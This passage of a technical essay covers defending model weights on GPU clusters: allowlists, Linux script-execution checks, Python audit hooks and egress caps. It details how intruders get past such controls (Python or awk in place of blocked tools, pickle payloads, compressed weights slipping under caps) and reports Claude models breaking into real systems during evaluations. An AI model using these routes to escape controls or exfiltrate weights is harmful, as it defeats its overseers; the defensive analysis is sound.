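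A short allowlist works well for a model server, whose software changes only when someone releases a new version. It works less well for training, because frameworks that compile code during a run may need a compiler on the node. On a research cluster where users choose their own images, the administrator also has to restrict them to images from an internal store or with an approved signature. Otherwise a user, or an intruder with the user's login, can start an image with more tools.

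**Lists for each role.** One list for the whole cluster has to include every tool that anybody needs. Separate lists can be much shorter. On Linux, ASD recommends fapolicyd, a program that enforces allowlists. Its rules can name users and groups, so an administrator can let the on-call engineers start a debugger and refuse it to everyone else on the same node. ASD's template for government plans likewise has organizations review allowed applications for each relevant group of users. A cluster's lists might look like this:

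| Programs | Build machine | Research node | Serving node | Emergency repair image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compilers and package installers | Yes | Only what the framework needs during a run | No | No |
| Python | Yes | Yes | Only if the model server needs it | Yes |
| Shell and file utilities | Yes | Yes | No, if the scheduler can start the server directly | Yes |
| Copying tools | For fetching source code and packages | One client, for internal storage | Only the program that fetches the model | No |
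| Debugger | No | On-call engineers | No | Yes |

For Windows hosts, ASD tells administrators to add Microsoft's recommended blocklist to prevent living off the land, and the Essential Eight requires it from level two on the machines that must have application control at that level. Such a blocklist makes exceptions to a broad approval, such as a rule that trusts everything Microsoft has signed. ASD also wants publisher rules to name the product as well as the publisher, so that each rule approves fewer programs.

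ASD names no equivalent list for Linux, so an administrator of GPU nodes has to write one, perhaps starting with the GTFOBins entries for programs that can run code or send data. Either blocklist covers only misuse that somebody has already noticed.

A shortened allowlist can also grow again without anyone deciding to extend it. Sedgewick and colleagues explain that many allowlisting products let the administrator name trusted updaters so that updates don't break approved software. The product then approves every file that a trusted updater installs or changes. This is reasonable for the operating system's patching service. But if an administrator gave Python's package installer the same status on a research node, any package a researcher downloaded would become approved software, and so would any package an intruder downloaded from the researcher's account.

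### The objection that Python has to stay

Removing curl or rsync takes no ability away from an intruder who can program, because the researchers still need Python, which can do the same jobs. Blocking the interpreter, the usual answer to a dangerous script language, would stop work on a research node. ASD wants ordinary users kept from starting script engines, but its examples are Windows tools such as PowerShell, which most office workers never open. Sedgewick and colleagues add that products that can block scripts only as a whole class generally do so by blocking the program that runs them.

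Defenders of short lists reply that an intruder who has to use Python needs more time and skill, and attracts more attention. The point about time and skill is weak when the intruder wants to copy model weights, because a beginner can write a script that reads a file and sends it elsewhere, and language models now write such scripts on request. The point is stronger for more elaborate tools, such as an implant that spreads between hosts, which take longer to rebuild in Python.

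How much a Python process stands out depends on the node. A serving node may run one Python program, which the scheduler starts, so a second would stand out. On a research node, Python starts all day, in notebooks, training jobs and the helper processes that load data. An intruder who uses rsync there leaves a record of a copying tool starting, often with the destination among its arguments. Without rsync, the intruder can make the same transfer from one of hundreds of Python processes, and a log of program starts will show only that somebody ran Python. Removing a tool can therefore make a theft harder to notice. It may be better to keep one copying tool, have everybody use it and log it carefully, though this helps only if Python cannot open the same network connections.

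The case for a shorter allowlist therefore holds for hosts with a fixed job. On research nodes, a short list is still worth having because it keeps out ready-made miners and implants, but it offers little protection against someone who only wants to copy a file the account can read.

### The objection that short lists slow repairs

Suppose a training run on 1,000 graphics processors hangs at three in the morning, and the engineer on call needs a debugger that is no longer on the allowlist. If approval takes two hours, the delay wastes 2,000 processor-hours. The engineer's manager will probably want the debugger back on every node the next day, and other teams will make similar requests. After a year of these additions, the list may be as long as it was before it was shortened, and its entries less carefully chosen.

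Sedgewick and colleagues recognize much of this problem. They warn that some users will bypass an allowlist if doing so is easy, and that the software may treat a newly patched program as unknown and block it, which may affect organizations that patch quickly the most. They advise testing how a product handles updates before relying on it, and say a product may be unsuitable if staff would have to switch it off to install security updates. They also say that an allowlist needs dedicated staff, as antivirus and intrusion detection systems do.

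There is some evidence that exceptions pile up in practice. Anthropic's first listed next step in 2025 was to resolve and reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, although it did not say how many concerned the allowlist. IDM's *ASD Flags Next Generation of Essential Eight* reports that 22% of Australian federal entities reached level two across the Essential Eight in 2025, up from 15% but below the 25% of 2023. ASD attributes the drop from 2023 to stricter requirements introduced in November 2023. These figures show that many organizations struggle with the eight measures as a whole, but not how much of the trouble comes from application control.

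The best reply is to prepare for emergencies. Under ASD's manual, only local administrator accounts and "break glass" accounts, which an organization keeps for emergencies, can bypass application control. Cluster operators can also keep a repair image ready, with a debugger and the usual diagnostic tools, and let the on-call engineer attach it to a failing job for an hour or two. This makes the tools available within minutes while keeping them off the node the rest of the time.

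Since a debugger can reach the weights of a running model, access to the repair image needs as much protection as access to the weight files. Anthropic's procedure for weight access would suit the repair image too. An employee authenticates with a physical security key, gives a reason and gets a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Large laboratories can arrange for someone to approve requests overnight, but this is probably impractical for a university group.

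Sedgewick and colleagues suggest that an allowlist that takes more work may still cost less in the long run if it prevents more incidents, but they offer no figures, and the answer will differ between a serving cluster that changes monthly and a research cluster that changes hourly. CERT NZ considers that organizations without the staff for an allowlist can often achieve the same purpose with software that detects and blocks malicious behavior. Sedgewick and colleagues think that organizations with trained staff and allowlisting built into their operating system should generally run it at least in audit mode. Although an allowlist in that mode will not stop a miner, it also will not delay a repair, and the administrator can use its log to find tools that nobody has used for months.

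## The case for making shells and Python obey the allowlist

If Python has to stay on a node's allowlist, an administrator can try to extend the list to the scripts that Python runs. An approved interpreter would then run only approved scripts, and an intruder with a stolen login could no longer use it to run whatever code they typed. Linux developers have worked on this idea for years, and the kernel now has most of the parts needed, but most interpreters do not yet support it.

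When a user directly runs a script that names its interpreter on its first line, the Linux kernel already applies the same rules to it as to any other program. If the user passes the same file to Python instead, the kernel checks only Python. In *Script execution control (was O_MAYEXEC)*, Salaün (2024) proposed to other kernel developers a way to make both routes give the same result.

Instructions can reach an interpreter without a script file. A researcher can type them at a prompt, pass them as an argument or feed them in from another program. In a notebook, the browser sends the text of each cell to a Python process that is already running. The operating system kernel has no script file to check in these cases, so a complete solution needs one rule for files and another for instructions that arrive in other ways.

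### fapolicyd

The Linux allowlisting program that ASD recommends, fapolicyd, closes part of the gap because it checks files when programs open them as well as when users run them. It relies on a kernel interface that Thurston, in *fapolicyd for fun and profit*, traces to virus scanning. When a program tries to open or run a file, the kernel pauses the attempt, passes the open file to fapolicyd and waits for it to allow or deny the attempt.

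fapolicyd's decision depends largely on whether it trusts the file. According to Red Hat's *Blocking and allowing applications by using fapolicyd*, it trusts files that the package manager has correctly installed and recorded in the package database. A plugin keeps fapolicyd up to date as packages change, and the administrator can add other files to a separate trust list.

By default, fapolicyd does not check whether a trusted file still has its original contents. The administrator can have it compare file sizes, which is fast but misses a replacement of the same length. Comparing SHA-256 hashes is safer but slows the system down. Ordinary users usually cannot change packaged files, so the default is riskiest where the administrator has added trusted files that researchers can edit.

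Having settled whether it trusts the file, fapolicyd goes through its rules in order and applies the first that matches. A rule can refer to the user, the program that is opening the file, and the file's path, type or hash. For an ordinary user, the main rules in Thurston's listing work like this:

1. Block a known way of starting programs indirectly through the system's own loader.
2. Let programs load compiled libraries only if fapolicyd trusts them.
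3. Let users start trusted programs.
4. Let programs open files of 22 script and bytecode types, including Python, Perl, R and awk, only if fapolicyd trusts them.
5. Allow shell scripts, whether trusted or not.
6. Block users from starting anything else, but let programs open it as data.

The rule on script files goes well beyond a basic allowlist. If a researcher writes a Python file and passes its name to Python, fapolicyd blocks Python from opening it. This check depends on how well fapolicyd recognizes file types, because it treats any file it does not recognize as data.

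Shell scripts are treated much more loosely, probably because so much of a Linux system depends on them. An untrusted shell script can start only trusted programs. This helps contain malware but is less useful against someone who wants to copy weights, because the trusted programs include tools for copying files.

The design goals Thurston gives for the policy shipped with fapolicyd are stricter than the rules in the listing. They require compiled programs and Python files to come from system directories, and they keep other languages disabled until the administrator enables them. Ordinary users cannot write to system directories, so under such a policy they can run packaged Python software but none of their own.

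Neither version restricts root much. In Thurston's listing, a trusted program that runs as root can open any file, so Python run as root can read any script. An intruder who becomes root escapes the script rules and could switch fapolicyd off anyway.

On a research node, fapolicyd's rules also can't match code that someone types at a prompt or in a notebook, because that code never passes through a script file. And fapolicyd would block PyTorch and other libraries that come in containers or through pip until the administrator declared them trusted.

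Red Hat explains how to approve a whole directory. This is a quick fix, but it is safe only if researchers cannot write to the directory. If they can, it is safer to mark the existing files as trusted and turn on hash checks, though the administrator must then update the database of trusted files after every edit.

Administrators should try any new policy in permissive mode, fapolicyd's version of audit mode, before enforcing it. Thurston warns that it "really is not too hard to deadlock your system", and a deadlock on a shared cluster would stop everybody's jobs.

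### Integrity Measurement Architecture

The Linux kernel has its own checker, the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which checks a file's contents instead of the package it came from. The administrator stores a signed hash with each file, in a field called an extended attribute. When someone uses the file, the kernel recomputes the hash and verifies the signature with a key it already holds.

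IMA can use the hash for appraisal or measurement. Appraisal compares the hash with the approved one and denies access if they differ, so it works as an allowlist. Measurement adds the hash to a list without blocking anything, and another machine can inspect the list later to find out what ran.

*Adding support for Linux IMA (Integrity Measurement Architecture)*, a proposal on Python's discussion forum, explains that IMA can prevent a modified copy of Python from running and checks a Python script that a user starts directly. It does not check a script that the user passes to Python by name, the modules that the script imports or code that the user types. Researchers do most of their work in those ways, so on their nodes IMA mainly protects the interpreter itself.

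A newer kernel module, Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE), had the same gap. IPE can approve files by where they are stored, for instance on a disk image whose contents the kernel verifies. Huang (2025), in *ipe*, notes that IPE could enforce its policy on the interpreter but had "no visibility into the scripts" the interpreter ran.

### A check that interpreters can request

Linux 6.14, released in early 2025, lets interpreters check whether the kernel would approve a script. The interpreter calls execveat, a system call for starting programs, with the new AT_EXECVE_CHECK flag. The kernel then makes all the checks it would make before starting the file and reports the result without starting it.

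An interpreter that supports the flag opens the script, has the kernel check the open file, and runs it only if the check succeeds. The Linux kernel documentation recommends checking the open file instead of its name, because someone could swap in a different file with the same name after the check but before the interpreter reads it.

Theodore Ts'o, a longtime kernel developer, asked why an interpreter could not just look up the file's permissions. Salaün (2025), in *Add O_DENY_WRITE (complement AT_EXECVE_CHECK)*, answered that such a lookup covers file permissions and storage settings but not the kernel's security modules. With AT_EXECVE_CHECK, an organization that already has an IMA or IPE policy can apply it to scripts without adding support for that policy to Python. The Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'AT_EXECVE_CHECK-v6.14-rc1'* connected IMA to the new check immediately, and Linux 6.19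 did the same for IPE.

The kernel cannot force an interpreter to use AT_EXECVE_CHECK or obey the result. Cook (2025), in *AT_EXECVE_CHECK introduction for v6.14-rc1*, presented the check to Linus Torvalds as something programs "opt in" to. The kernel cannot distinguish Python reading a script from Python reading a table of numbers, and only Python can determine whether it is about to treat what it reads as instructions.

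Nor should every interpreter enforce the answer all the time, because that would break most existing systems on the day of the upgrade. Linux 6.14 therefore added two securebits, which are on/off settings attached to a process:

- **SECBIT_EXEC_RESTRICT_FILE** tells an interpreter to run a file only if the kernel's check succeeds.
- **SECBIT_EXEC_DENY_INTERACTIVE** tells it to refuse typed commands and instructions passed as arguments. It may still accept input that comes straight from a file, if the file passes the check.

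A login service, a service manager or a container runtime can set these bits before it starts anything else. The patch that introduced them, *security* (2024), lets a process set them without special privileges, and every process it starts inherits them. Each bit also has a lock that prevents later processes from clearing it.

The Linux kernel documentation describes a use for each of the four combinations.

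| Restrict files | Deny typed input | What the interpreter does | Threat it addresses | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Runs everything, but still performs the check so that the system can log it | None, since the system trusts every user and file | The default, and preparation for a stricter setting |
| On | Off | Runs only approved files, but accepts typed commands | Malicious scripts that trusted users run by mistake | Partly restricted user sessions |
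| Off | On | Runs any file, but refuses typed commands | Arbitrary commands, which are much harder to verify than files | Services whose script files another mechanism already verifies |
| On | On | Runs only approved files and refuses typed commands | Malicious scripts that untrusted users try to run | System services that need only trusted scripts |

Restricting files while allowing typed commands would protect a researcher who runs downloaded code without reading it. It would do little against an intruder in the researcher's account, who could type or paste the same instructions. To stop that intruder, the administrator must set both bits, which also prevents the researcher from using a prompt or a notebook.

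According to Salaün, an interpreter can check a script file whether the user starts it directly, passes its name to the interpreter, feeds it in as input or calls it as a module. The interpreter has to refuse code that arrives as an argument, from another program or from the keyboard, because there is no reliable way to tell where that code came from.

The bits also depend on how the administrator configures the rest of the system. The most important condition is that no user can both write to a file and run it, a principle called write xor execute. One simple way to ensure this is to forbid execution on every disk area where users can save files. Compiled libraries need the same treatment, which requires changing the C library, the shared code that loads them for nearly every program on Linux.

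A strict write-xor-execute policy would block code that machine learning frameworks compile at runtime, and exempting the directory where they store it would weaken the policy for everyone who can write there. The kernel developer Andy Lutomirski called a closely related rule for program memory "a mess" in the discussion of Salaün's 2025 proposal, because nobody had worked out how it should treat programs that compile code as they run.

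The slides for *Closing the script execution control gap* (Salaün, 2024) describe a more mundane obstacle. The check follows the kernel's rules for programs, so a script and every script library it uses need execute permission. Python's library files normally lack that permission because Python only reads them. An administrator would have to grant it to thousands of files on a typical machine learning installation, and again after each update.

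### From O_MAYEXEC to Linux 6.14

The design comes from CLIP OS, a hardened version of Linux from France's cybersecurity agency. Its developers added a flag named O_MAYEXEC, which an interpreter could set when opening a file to run its contents. The kernel could then refuse to open the file. Salaün (2024) reports that CLIP OS used this for more than a decade with customized interpreters, including bash, Perl, Python and Java. The developers also stopped Python from running interactively.

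CLIP OS is the best evidence that the approach can work, but one organization chose every program on it and could rebuild any interpreter. ChromeOS, Google's system for laptops, has a similar arrangement and similar advantages. The approach is much harder to apply on a GPU node where researchers install whatever they need that week.

Salaün sent the first version for the standard kernel to other developers on December 12, 2018, and the twenty-third exactly six years later. Earlier versions put the check in the system call that opens files, then in one that tests access, and then in a new system call. The July 2024 version settled on two parts: the kernel checks whether a file may run, and the securebits determine whether interpreters must act on the result.

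Somebody with write access could still change a script after the interpreter checks it but before the interpreter reads it. While the kernel runs a program, it stops other processes from opening the program's file for writing, but it doesn't protect scripts this way. In August 2025, Salaün proposed another flag, O_DENY_WRITE, which would have let an interpreter block changes to a script while reading it.

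Christian Brauner, who maintains the kernel's file-handling code, rejected O_DENY_WRITE, arguing that any program could use it to make files unwritable and disrupt other software, and that the work belonged in the interpreters. Aleksa Sarai, a developer at SUSE, suggested that interpreters could instead map the script into memory in a private mode. Lutomirski tested this and found that later changes to the file still showed up. Salaün soon described O_DENY_WRITE as abandoned.

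The race matters only if an intruder can write to an approved script. Sarai expected organizations with strict requirements to keep such scripts on verified storage, which is read-only. On a cluster, that means putting them in a read-only image and not in a project directory that the whole group can edit. IMA may help with scripts stored elsewhere. Roberto Sassu, a developer at Huawei, explained that its measurement mode can record that one process had a file open for writing while another used it. IMA would need one more check to do this for scripts, and it would report the change without preventing it.

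Lutomirski's more basic complaint was that AT_EXECVE_CHECK does not identify the interpreter that would run the file. The kernel might approve a file because it is a harmless Python script, but another interpreter might read the same text quite differently. Salaün replied that the flag checks only whether the kernel would execute the file. That is a fair description, but the approval is coarser than administrators might expect.

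### Which interpreters perform the check

The kernel's part of the work looks settled, since the 2026 documentation for Linux 7.2 still describes the flag and the two bits in the same terms. The original code included a small example interpreter to show other developers what to change.

Adoption by real interpreters is much weaker. *Adding support for Linux IMA (Integrity Measurement Architecture)* offers to add the check to CPython, the standard version of Python. It reports finding an open issue for similar work in Perl and nothing for bash, though it notes there might be more.

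A Python developer replied that such a change was probably not "on the table" for the official version. Users would expect it to be complete and secure, and the project lacked the staff to promise that. The developer recommended building a custom interpreter with audit hooks, and offered to add or repair hooks if needed.

Python's developers had been more receptive than this in 2019, when Dower (2019), in the mailing-list discussion *PEP 578*, thought that using O_MAYEXEC by default might be "a good opportunity in the future". Salaün links to a trial implementation for Python in spython, an example of a restricted Python that Steve Dower maintains, but it was written for an earlier version of the kernel patches.

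Setting both securebits on a node with ordinary copies of bash and Python may therefore have no effect, because neither program checks them. The bits are easy to set and produce no error, so the node can look protected when it is not. Before relying on them, an administrator should read the release notes of each interpreter on the node and confirm that the interpreter refuses to run an unapproved script.

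"Each interpreter" covers more programs than people tend to expect. In July 2024, Boris Lukashev, who writes attack tools, told Salaün that attackers could get around the restriction with a text-processing language such as awk, so the restriction would slow down only unskilled ones. Salaün replied that "security is not binary" and that awk needed the same change as other interpreters. He added that some hardened systems could get real guarantees because they control all their programs.

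How practical script checks are depends on the machine. A standard Linux server has awk, Perl, several shells and a debugger with its own script language, and if even one of these is left unmodified, it can still run scripts that the others would refuse. A container image that holds one model server and one interpreter needs only one modification. A short allowlist makes script checks practical because nobody has to rebuild the interpreters that the administrator removes.

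The Linux kernel documentation suggests that interpreters for tightly controlled systems could enforce the check permanently, without consulting the securebits. An organization that builds its own images could put such a Python in its serving image instead of relying on the container runtime to set the securebits. This does not help if users can start a different image with an ordinary Python.

### What Python's audit hooks record

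Python's developers recommend audit hooks as the alternative, and Python has supported them since version 3.8. Dower (2018) proposed them in *PEP 578*, along with a separate hook for opening files that contain code. Before Python does something sensitive, such as compiling text into a program, importing a module or opening a network connection, it calls the audit hook with the name of the event and some details. The hook can log the event, cancel the operation or end the process.

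Python's hooks can capture typed instructions, which fapolicyd and IMA miss. Python compiles these instructions before running them, and the compilation hook receives their text. On a research node, an organization could use this hook to record what people ran in their notebooks, which a log of program starts would not contain.

Guidance from the Python project lists events that defenders should always care about, including attempts to bypass auditing, attempts to load code that fails its signature or access checks, the use of debugging and process-inspection functions, and most network access. Several of these are routine on a GPU node. Distributed training jobs open network connections all the time, so an organization that logs every connection will mostly record its own legitimate activity.

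A custom Python could use AT_EXECVE_CHECK in the separate hook for code files to have the kernel check each script and module, which would give the organization much of what the official version lacks. Checking files would not cover every way to run code. *Auditing Hooks and Security Transparency for Python* (zooba and christianheimes, 2019) says administrators must also deal with code that does not come from a file, code in arguments and code from other programs. It also recommends ignoring environment variables and setting strict access rules on home and temporary directories.

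Audit hooks are a poor way to confine someone who can already run Python code. Python's *Clarify in docs that sys.addaudithook is not for sandboxes* warns that malicious code can "trivially disable or bypass" hooks that a Python program adds for itself. Security hooks have to be written in C and added before Python starts. Even then, the organization should remove modules that can change arbitrary memory, since malicious code could use them to alter the hooks.

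The warning followed a misunderstanding about what audit hooks are for. The organizers of a hacking contest had built a challenge around the hooks, and people then told Python's security team about several ways to defeat them, according to vstinner (2021), a Python core developer. Vstinner pointed out that the design had explicitly excluded using hooks as a sandbox.

Removing the risky modules would be difficult on a machine learning host. The documentation's example is ctypes, which lets Python code call compiled libraries and access memory directly, but PyTorch depends on it. Much of a training job also runs in compiled libraries, whose actions do not generate Python events. An organization can use hooks on a research node to collect evidence about ordinary use, but it should not rely on them to stop a skilled intruder.

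### When researchers approve their own code

Even if every interpreter on a research node performed the kernel's check, somebody would still have to approve the researchers' scripts. If a researcher changes a training script thirty times in a day and a colleague spends five minutes approving each change, the approvals take two and a half hours of the colleague's day, which most teams would not tolerate for long.

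The easy option of letting researchers approve their own code defeats the purpose of the allowlist, because an intruder with a researcher's login can approve code too. If the policy depends only on execute permission, the intruder can grant it to any file the researcher owns. If the policy depends on a signature and the signing key is available to the researcher's account, the intruder can sign scripts.

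Salaün acknowledges that developers and administrators may need to write and run their own scripts, while system services may not need to. When Salaün presented the redesign in July 2024, one reviewer raised the case of an attacker already at a shell prompt. Salaün answered that the system must be able to trust every process that led to the current one. On a GPU node, everything the intruder starts descends from a login session that the intruder controls. The login service would have to set and lock both bits before that session began, which would also leave the researcher without a prompt to work at.

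Salaün gave a similar answer to questions about code that exists only in memory. In his view, hostile code is already running by that stage, so script control comes too late to help. The mechanism is meant to keep an attacker from running a first piece of code on a trusted system. An attacker with a stolen login to a machine that exists to run its users' code can already do that.

As a compromise, an organization could require researchers to touch a physical key for each signature, although doing so thirty times a day would be tedious. It could also let researchers run unapproved code only on nodes that cannot reach the valuable weights, and require a second person to review each script before it runs on the other nodes. Reviews would then happen once per experiment instead of once per edit. Reviewers would need to know what to look for, since nearly every training script contains a line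 that saves a checkpoint.

### Approved code and untrusted data

Even on a node that runs only approved scripts, a script can do what an intruder wants if it acts on data the intruder supplies. Salaün lists this among the design's limits and gives the example of functions that run text as code. A script that passes its input to such a function is itself an interpreter, and the kernel checks only the script, not the input.

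Python's pickle format, which many older model files use, is a well-known example of this in machine learning. A pickle file can contain instructions that Python carries out while loading it. The kernel treats the file as data, and the approved loading library opens it in the normal way, so the allowlist doesn't block those instructions. Newer versions of PyTorch refuse most of them by default, and some other formats hold only numbers, so a team can avoid the problem by converting its old files and no longer making exceptions for them.

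Configuration files are harder to control because they need not contain code. Training scripts commonly read their checkpoint location from a configuration file. If an approved script accepts any address, whoever can edit its configuration can choose where the weights go, and all the programs and scripts involved will still pass every check. The administrator can fix the destination inside the approved script, or limit the storage accounts and network addresses that the node can reach.

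Script control also affects compiled copying tools, such as curl and rsync, only indirectly. They are not interpreters in the relevant sense and take the file and destination as arguments, so the kernel has no script to check. If the shell refuses typed commands, an intruder with a stolen login has no prompt from which to start them, provided that the administrator has also closed any remote file-transfer service that works without a shell. If the shell accepts typed commands, as it must on a node where researchers work interactively, the intruder can start an approved copying tool without running a script.

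## The case for limiting what leaves the host instead of what runs

Approving programs or scripts in advance is difficult on a research node because people have to run code that nobody has reviewed. Another approach is to allow unreviewed code and restrict the data that leaves the host. Researchers can then run whatever they like on the host that holds the weights, and so can an intruder with a researcher's login, but very little data can leave.

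The approach relies on model weights being much larger than the results researchers need to take away. A frontier model's weights take up a terabyte or more, while a researcher usually needs only some charts, a table of scores and a few sample answers. An ordinary data center connection of ten gigabits per second carries a terabyte in about 13 minutes. If the host could send out only 400 kilobytes an hour, the same terabyte would take about 285 years, whether the intruder used rsync, Python or their own program.

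Upload limits can protect model weights because the weights are so large, an advantage defenders rarely have. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post by Ryan Greenblatt for the AI safety organization Redwood Research, contrasts weights with emails and source code, which are small. A cap that holds back the weights will still let through a password, a training script or a description of a new training method, so protecting these smaller secrets requires other controls.

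### Three interfaces to the weights

At SL3, where authorized users may not read the weight files directly, RAND suggests three kinds of interface to replace that access. An organization can use different ones for different copies of the weights, as long as every route to every copy goes through an interface that its security team considers strong enough.

The security team certifies a few functions as hard to abuse for extracting the weights. Users can call only these functions and can't run their own code on the machine that holds the weights. For a finished model, one such function can take text and return text. Researchers who fine-tune a model can use the pair of functions described earlier, which pass inputs and correction signals through the model.

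A secure environment can let authorized users run any code but limit the total amount of data that comes out, for instance to less than 1% of the size of the weights per year. In RAND's example, a server has one connection that only takes in code and data, and another that returns results at no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. This suits researchers who rewrite their programs all day, because nobody has to approve the programs.

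On an isolated network, which has no outside connection, engineers can run any code and produce unlimited output. The organization disables USB, Bluetooth and similar links, and keeps storage devices from entering or leaving the room. People can still carry out the little they remember or write down, but 100 gigabytes would fill about 33 million pages at three kilobytes a page. RAND considers isolation promising for the most flexible work, but expensive and hard to extend to many people. It also expects that making sure nobody is carrying a digital device may become harder.

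RAND would let up to 100 people use the capped environment and up to 50 use the isolated one. The researcher in the opening case could keep using Python in either.

Isolation also needs testing, because a configuration mistake can undo it without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security evaluations, after a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment gave them internet access. That environment was for testing models, not storing weights, but the same mistake would defeat an isolated research network. At SL4, RAND wants software next to the weights that constantly tries to contact an outside address, and a team that searches for other ways out.

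### How a narrow function can leak a whole model

A reviewer who looks at only one call to a function can easily underestimate how much data the function can reveal. The function mentioned earlier, which returns a single weight, reveals only two bytes per call. But a program that calls it a million times a second can collect a terabyte, or 500 billion weights, in less than six days.

The function can reveal weights without returning them. Suppose it holds two secret numbers, multiplies the caller's input by one, adds the other and returns the result. A caller can recover both numbers in two calls. An input of zero returns the number that the function adds, and subtracting that number from the result for an input of one gives the multiplier.

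A language model has billions of hidden weights and far more complicated arithmetic, so nobody can solve for all the weights this way. But its answers depend on the weights and can reveal something about them. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that recovered the exact weights of a simple classifier, and the exact final layer of a larger model, using only ordinary customer access.

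The security team therefore has to estimate what a function could reveal over all the calls a user can make. Limiting the calls helps, and RAND's SL3 limits how many times per second anyone can query the model with one set of credentials, even over several simultaneous connections. A cap on output also helps, because even if the reviewers have misjudged a function, it cannot leak more data than the cap allows.

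### What a cap lets through

There are 8,760 hours in a year, so a cap of 400 kilobytes an hour passes about 3.5 gigabytes annually, or 0.35% of a one-terabyte model. (RAND equates this rate with about 100 bits per second, but it is about 890, so an administrator should work from the hourly figure.)

A thief needs less data than the full model file. RAND points out that models still perform decently when each weight is cut from the usual sixteen bits to four. Many large models also consist of specialized parts, called experts, and a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. Together, these reductions would shrink a terabyte to about 63 gigabytes. RAND advises defenders to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the model's size in memory, and preferably to assume it is even smaller.

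If the useful part of a one-terabyte model is 100 gigabytes, the cap of 400 kilobytes an hour would let 3.5% of that part leave in a year, exceeding the 1% target. Meeting the target would require a cap of about 114 kilobytes an hour.

Even a tenth may be too generous. From tests on fairly small models, Brown and colleagues estimate that a thief could compress weights by 16 to 100 times with little loss of quality, which could shorten a theft from months to days. Compressed 100 times, a terabyte of weights becomes ten gigabytes, which would take just under three years to leave the host under the 400-kilobyte cap. That is a long time for a theft to go unnoticed, and the model may be obsolete by then, but a looser cap would leave much less margin.

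The number of accounts matters as much as the size of the model. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could have a quota of one gigabyte of output a month, with a hard limit of perhaps 50 accounts. One account would need more than eight years to send out the useful part of the model, which is 100 gigabytes. Fifty accounts could send out 600 gigabytes in a year, enough for six copies. If all 100 people whom RAND would allow into the capped environment had the same quota, they could send out 1.2 terabytes a year, more than the entire model.

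The organization must therefore cap the total as well as each account. If the total is limited to 1% of a terabyte per year, 50 researchers would share ten gigabytes, or about 17 megabytes each per month. That is enough for tables and charts, but sending one log file by mistake could exhaust it. RAND expects that organizations may need new tools to send results compactly and to keep people from using up their quotas by accident.

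Separate caps for each server have the same weakness. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which 10,000 compromised servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. If each server were allowed to send 400 kilobytes an hour, together they could leak a one-terabyte model in about ten days.

RAND's two highest security levels, SL4 and SL5, both limit the total amount of data that may leave. At SL4, the limit covers every connection between the weights' protected environment and the outside world. RAND suggests a limit of 5% of the size of the weights per year, but calls for more research on the right figure. At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave an isolated network by any means, including paper. The table applies these limits to a one-terabyte model.

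| Limit | Output in a year | Share of the full 1 TB | Share of a useful 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 KB an hour in total | 3.5 GB | 0.35% | 3.5% |
| 1 GB a month, one account | 12 GB | 1.2% | 12% |
| 1 GB a month, 50 accounts | 600 GB | 60% | 600% |
| SL4: 5% of the weights a year | 50 GB | 5% | 50% |
| SL5: 50 GB a month | 600 GB | 60% | 600% |

The SL5 limit is surprisingly loose for a model of this size. It makes more sense as a backstop, because SL5 also requires several people to review and approve anything that leaves the network, and any storage device they use must be too small to hold 1% of the weights. The limit is also a fixed amount, so it is stricter for larger models. For a 20-terabyte model, 600 gigabytes is 3%.

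Small models are much harder to protect with a cap on output. Limiting a ten-gigabyte model's yearly output to 1% of its size would leave all its researchers together with about 11 kilobytes an hour, roughly four pages of text. RAND accepts that limiting output may become impractical if much smaller models gain capabilities that would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

### Where the limit goes and what has to cross it

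A limit of 400 kilobytes an hour can't work on a single training node, because training nodes constantly exchange data with one another and with shared storage, so the limit has to apply to data leaving the whole group. RAND allows the protected environment at SL4 to be anything from one device to an entire data center. Intruders inside a large environment can still copy the weights from server to server, but the limit still applies to any copy they try to send out.

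The intruder must also be unable to change the limit. If software on the node enforces it, anyone with root access there can switch it off. At SL4, RAND calls for hardware to enforce it, for example through cables with limited bandwidth. Traffic must also pass through simple, specialized devices that cannot run arbitrary code. Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research adds that several independently built monitors could measure traffic on the same cable, so an attacker would have to defeat all of them.

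A few legitimate transfers are as large as the weights. A company may train a model in one data center, serve it from several others and keep backups elsewhere. The training run described earlier saves an eight-terabyte checkpoint every three hours. Sending one checkpoint under the 400-kilobyte cap would take more than 2,000 years, so large copies need a separate route.

For full copies of the weights, RAND requires the approvals described earlier, a number of copies fixed in advance, a record of each transfer, and the same access controls on the new copies. Greenblatt suggests in the Redwood Research post that staff might physically carry the weights from the training site to the serving site. Either arrangement can work for a finished model that moves a few times a year.

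Neither is practical for eight checkpoints a day. The organization can keep routine backups inside the protected environment, which leaves them exposed to the same fire or power failure, or it can let an automatic service copy them elsewhere. That service is an obvious target because whoever controls it can get around the cap. The administrator can reduce the risk by fixing the destination, encrypting each checkpoint before the service receives it, and keeping the decryption key only at the destination. An intruder who diverted a copy would then be unable to read it.

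### Anthropic's egress controls

In May 2025, Anthropic announced new security measures that included "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the environments that hold model weights. Security systems can block the traffic when someone uses an unusual amount of bandwidth. Anthropic singled out these controls as more specific to model weights than the other measures, many of which followed established practice elsewhere.

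Anthropic expected to lower the limits until an intruder would find it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed, even after compromising much of the company's other security. To set the limits, staff had to find out how data was leaving the company's systems, which had already improved their ability to detect and respond to intrusions. Anthropic also saw the controls as preparation for keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, if that became necessary.

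By February 2026, Anthropic was listing egress controls first among ten notable protections for its weights. It said these controls make the theft of several terabytes slower and easier to detect. A related control prevents anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter. The list does not give the permitted transfer rate, so outsiders cannot work out how long a theft would take.

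Anthropic excludes both nation-state attackers and "sophisticated insiders" from the scope of these protections. It defines sophisticated insiders as those who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. The researcher in the opening case would therefore be out of scope if they decided to steal the model, but a criminal group that stole the researcher's login would be in scope, even though it would start with the same access.

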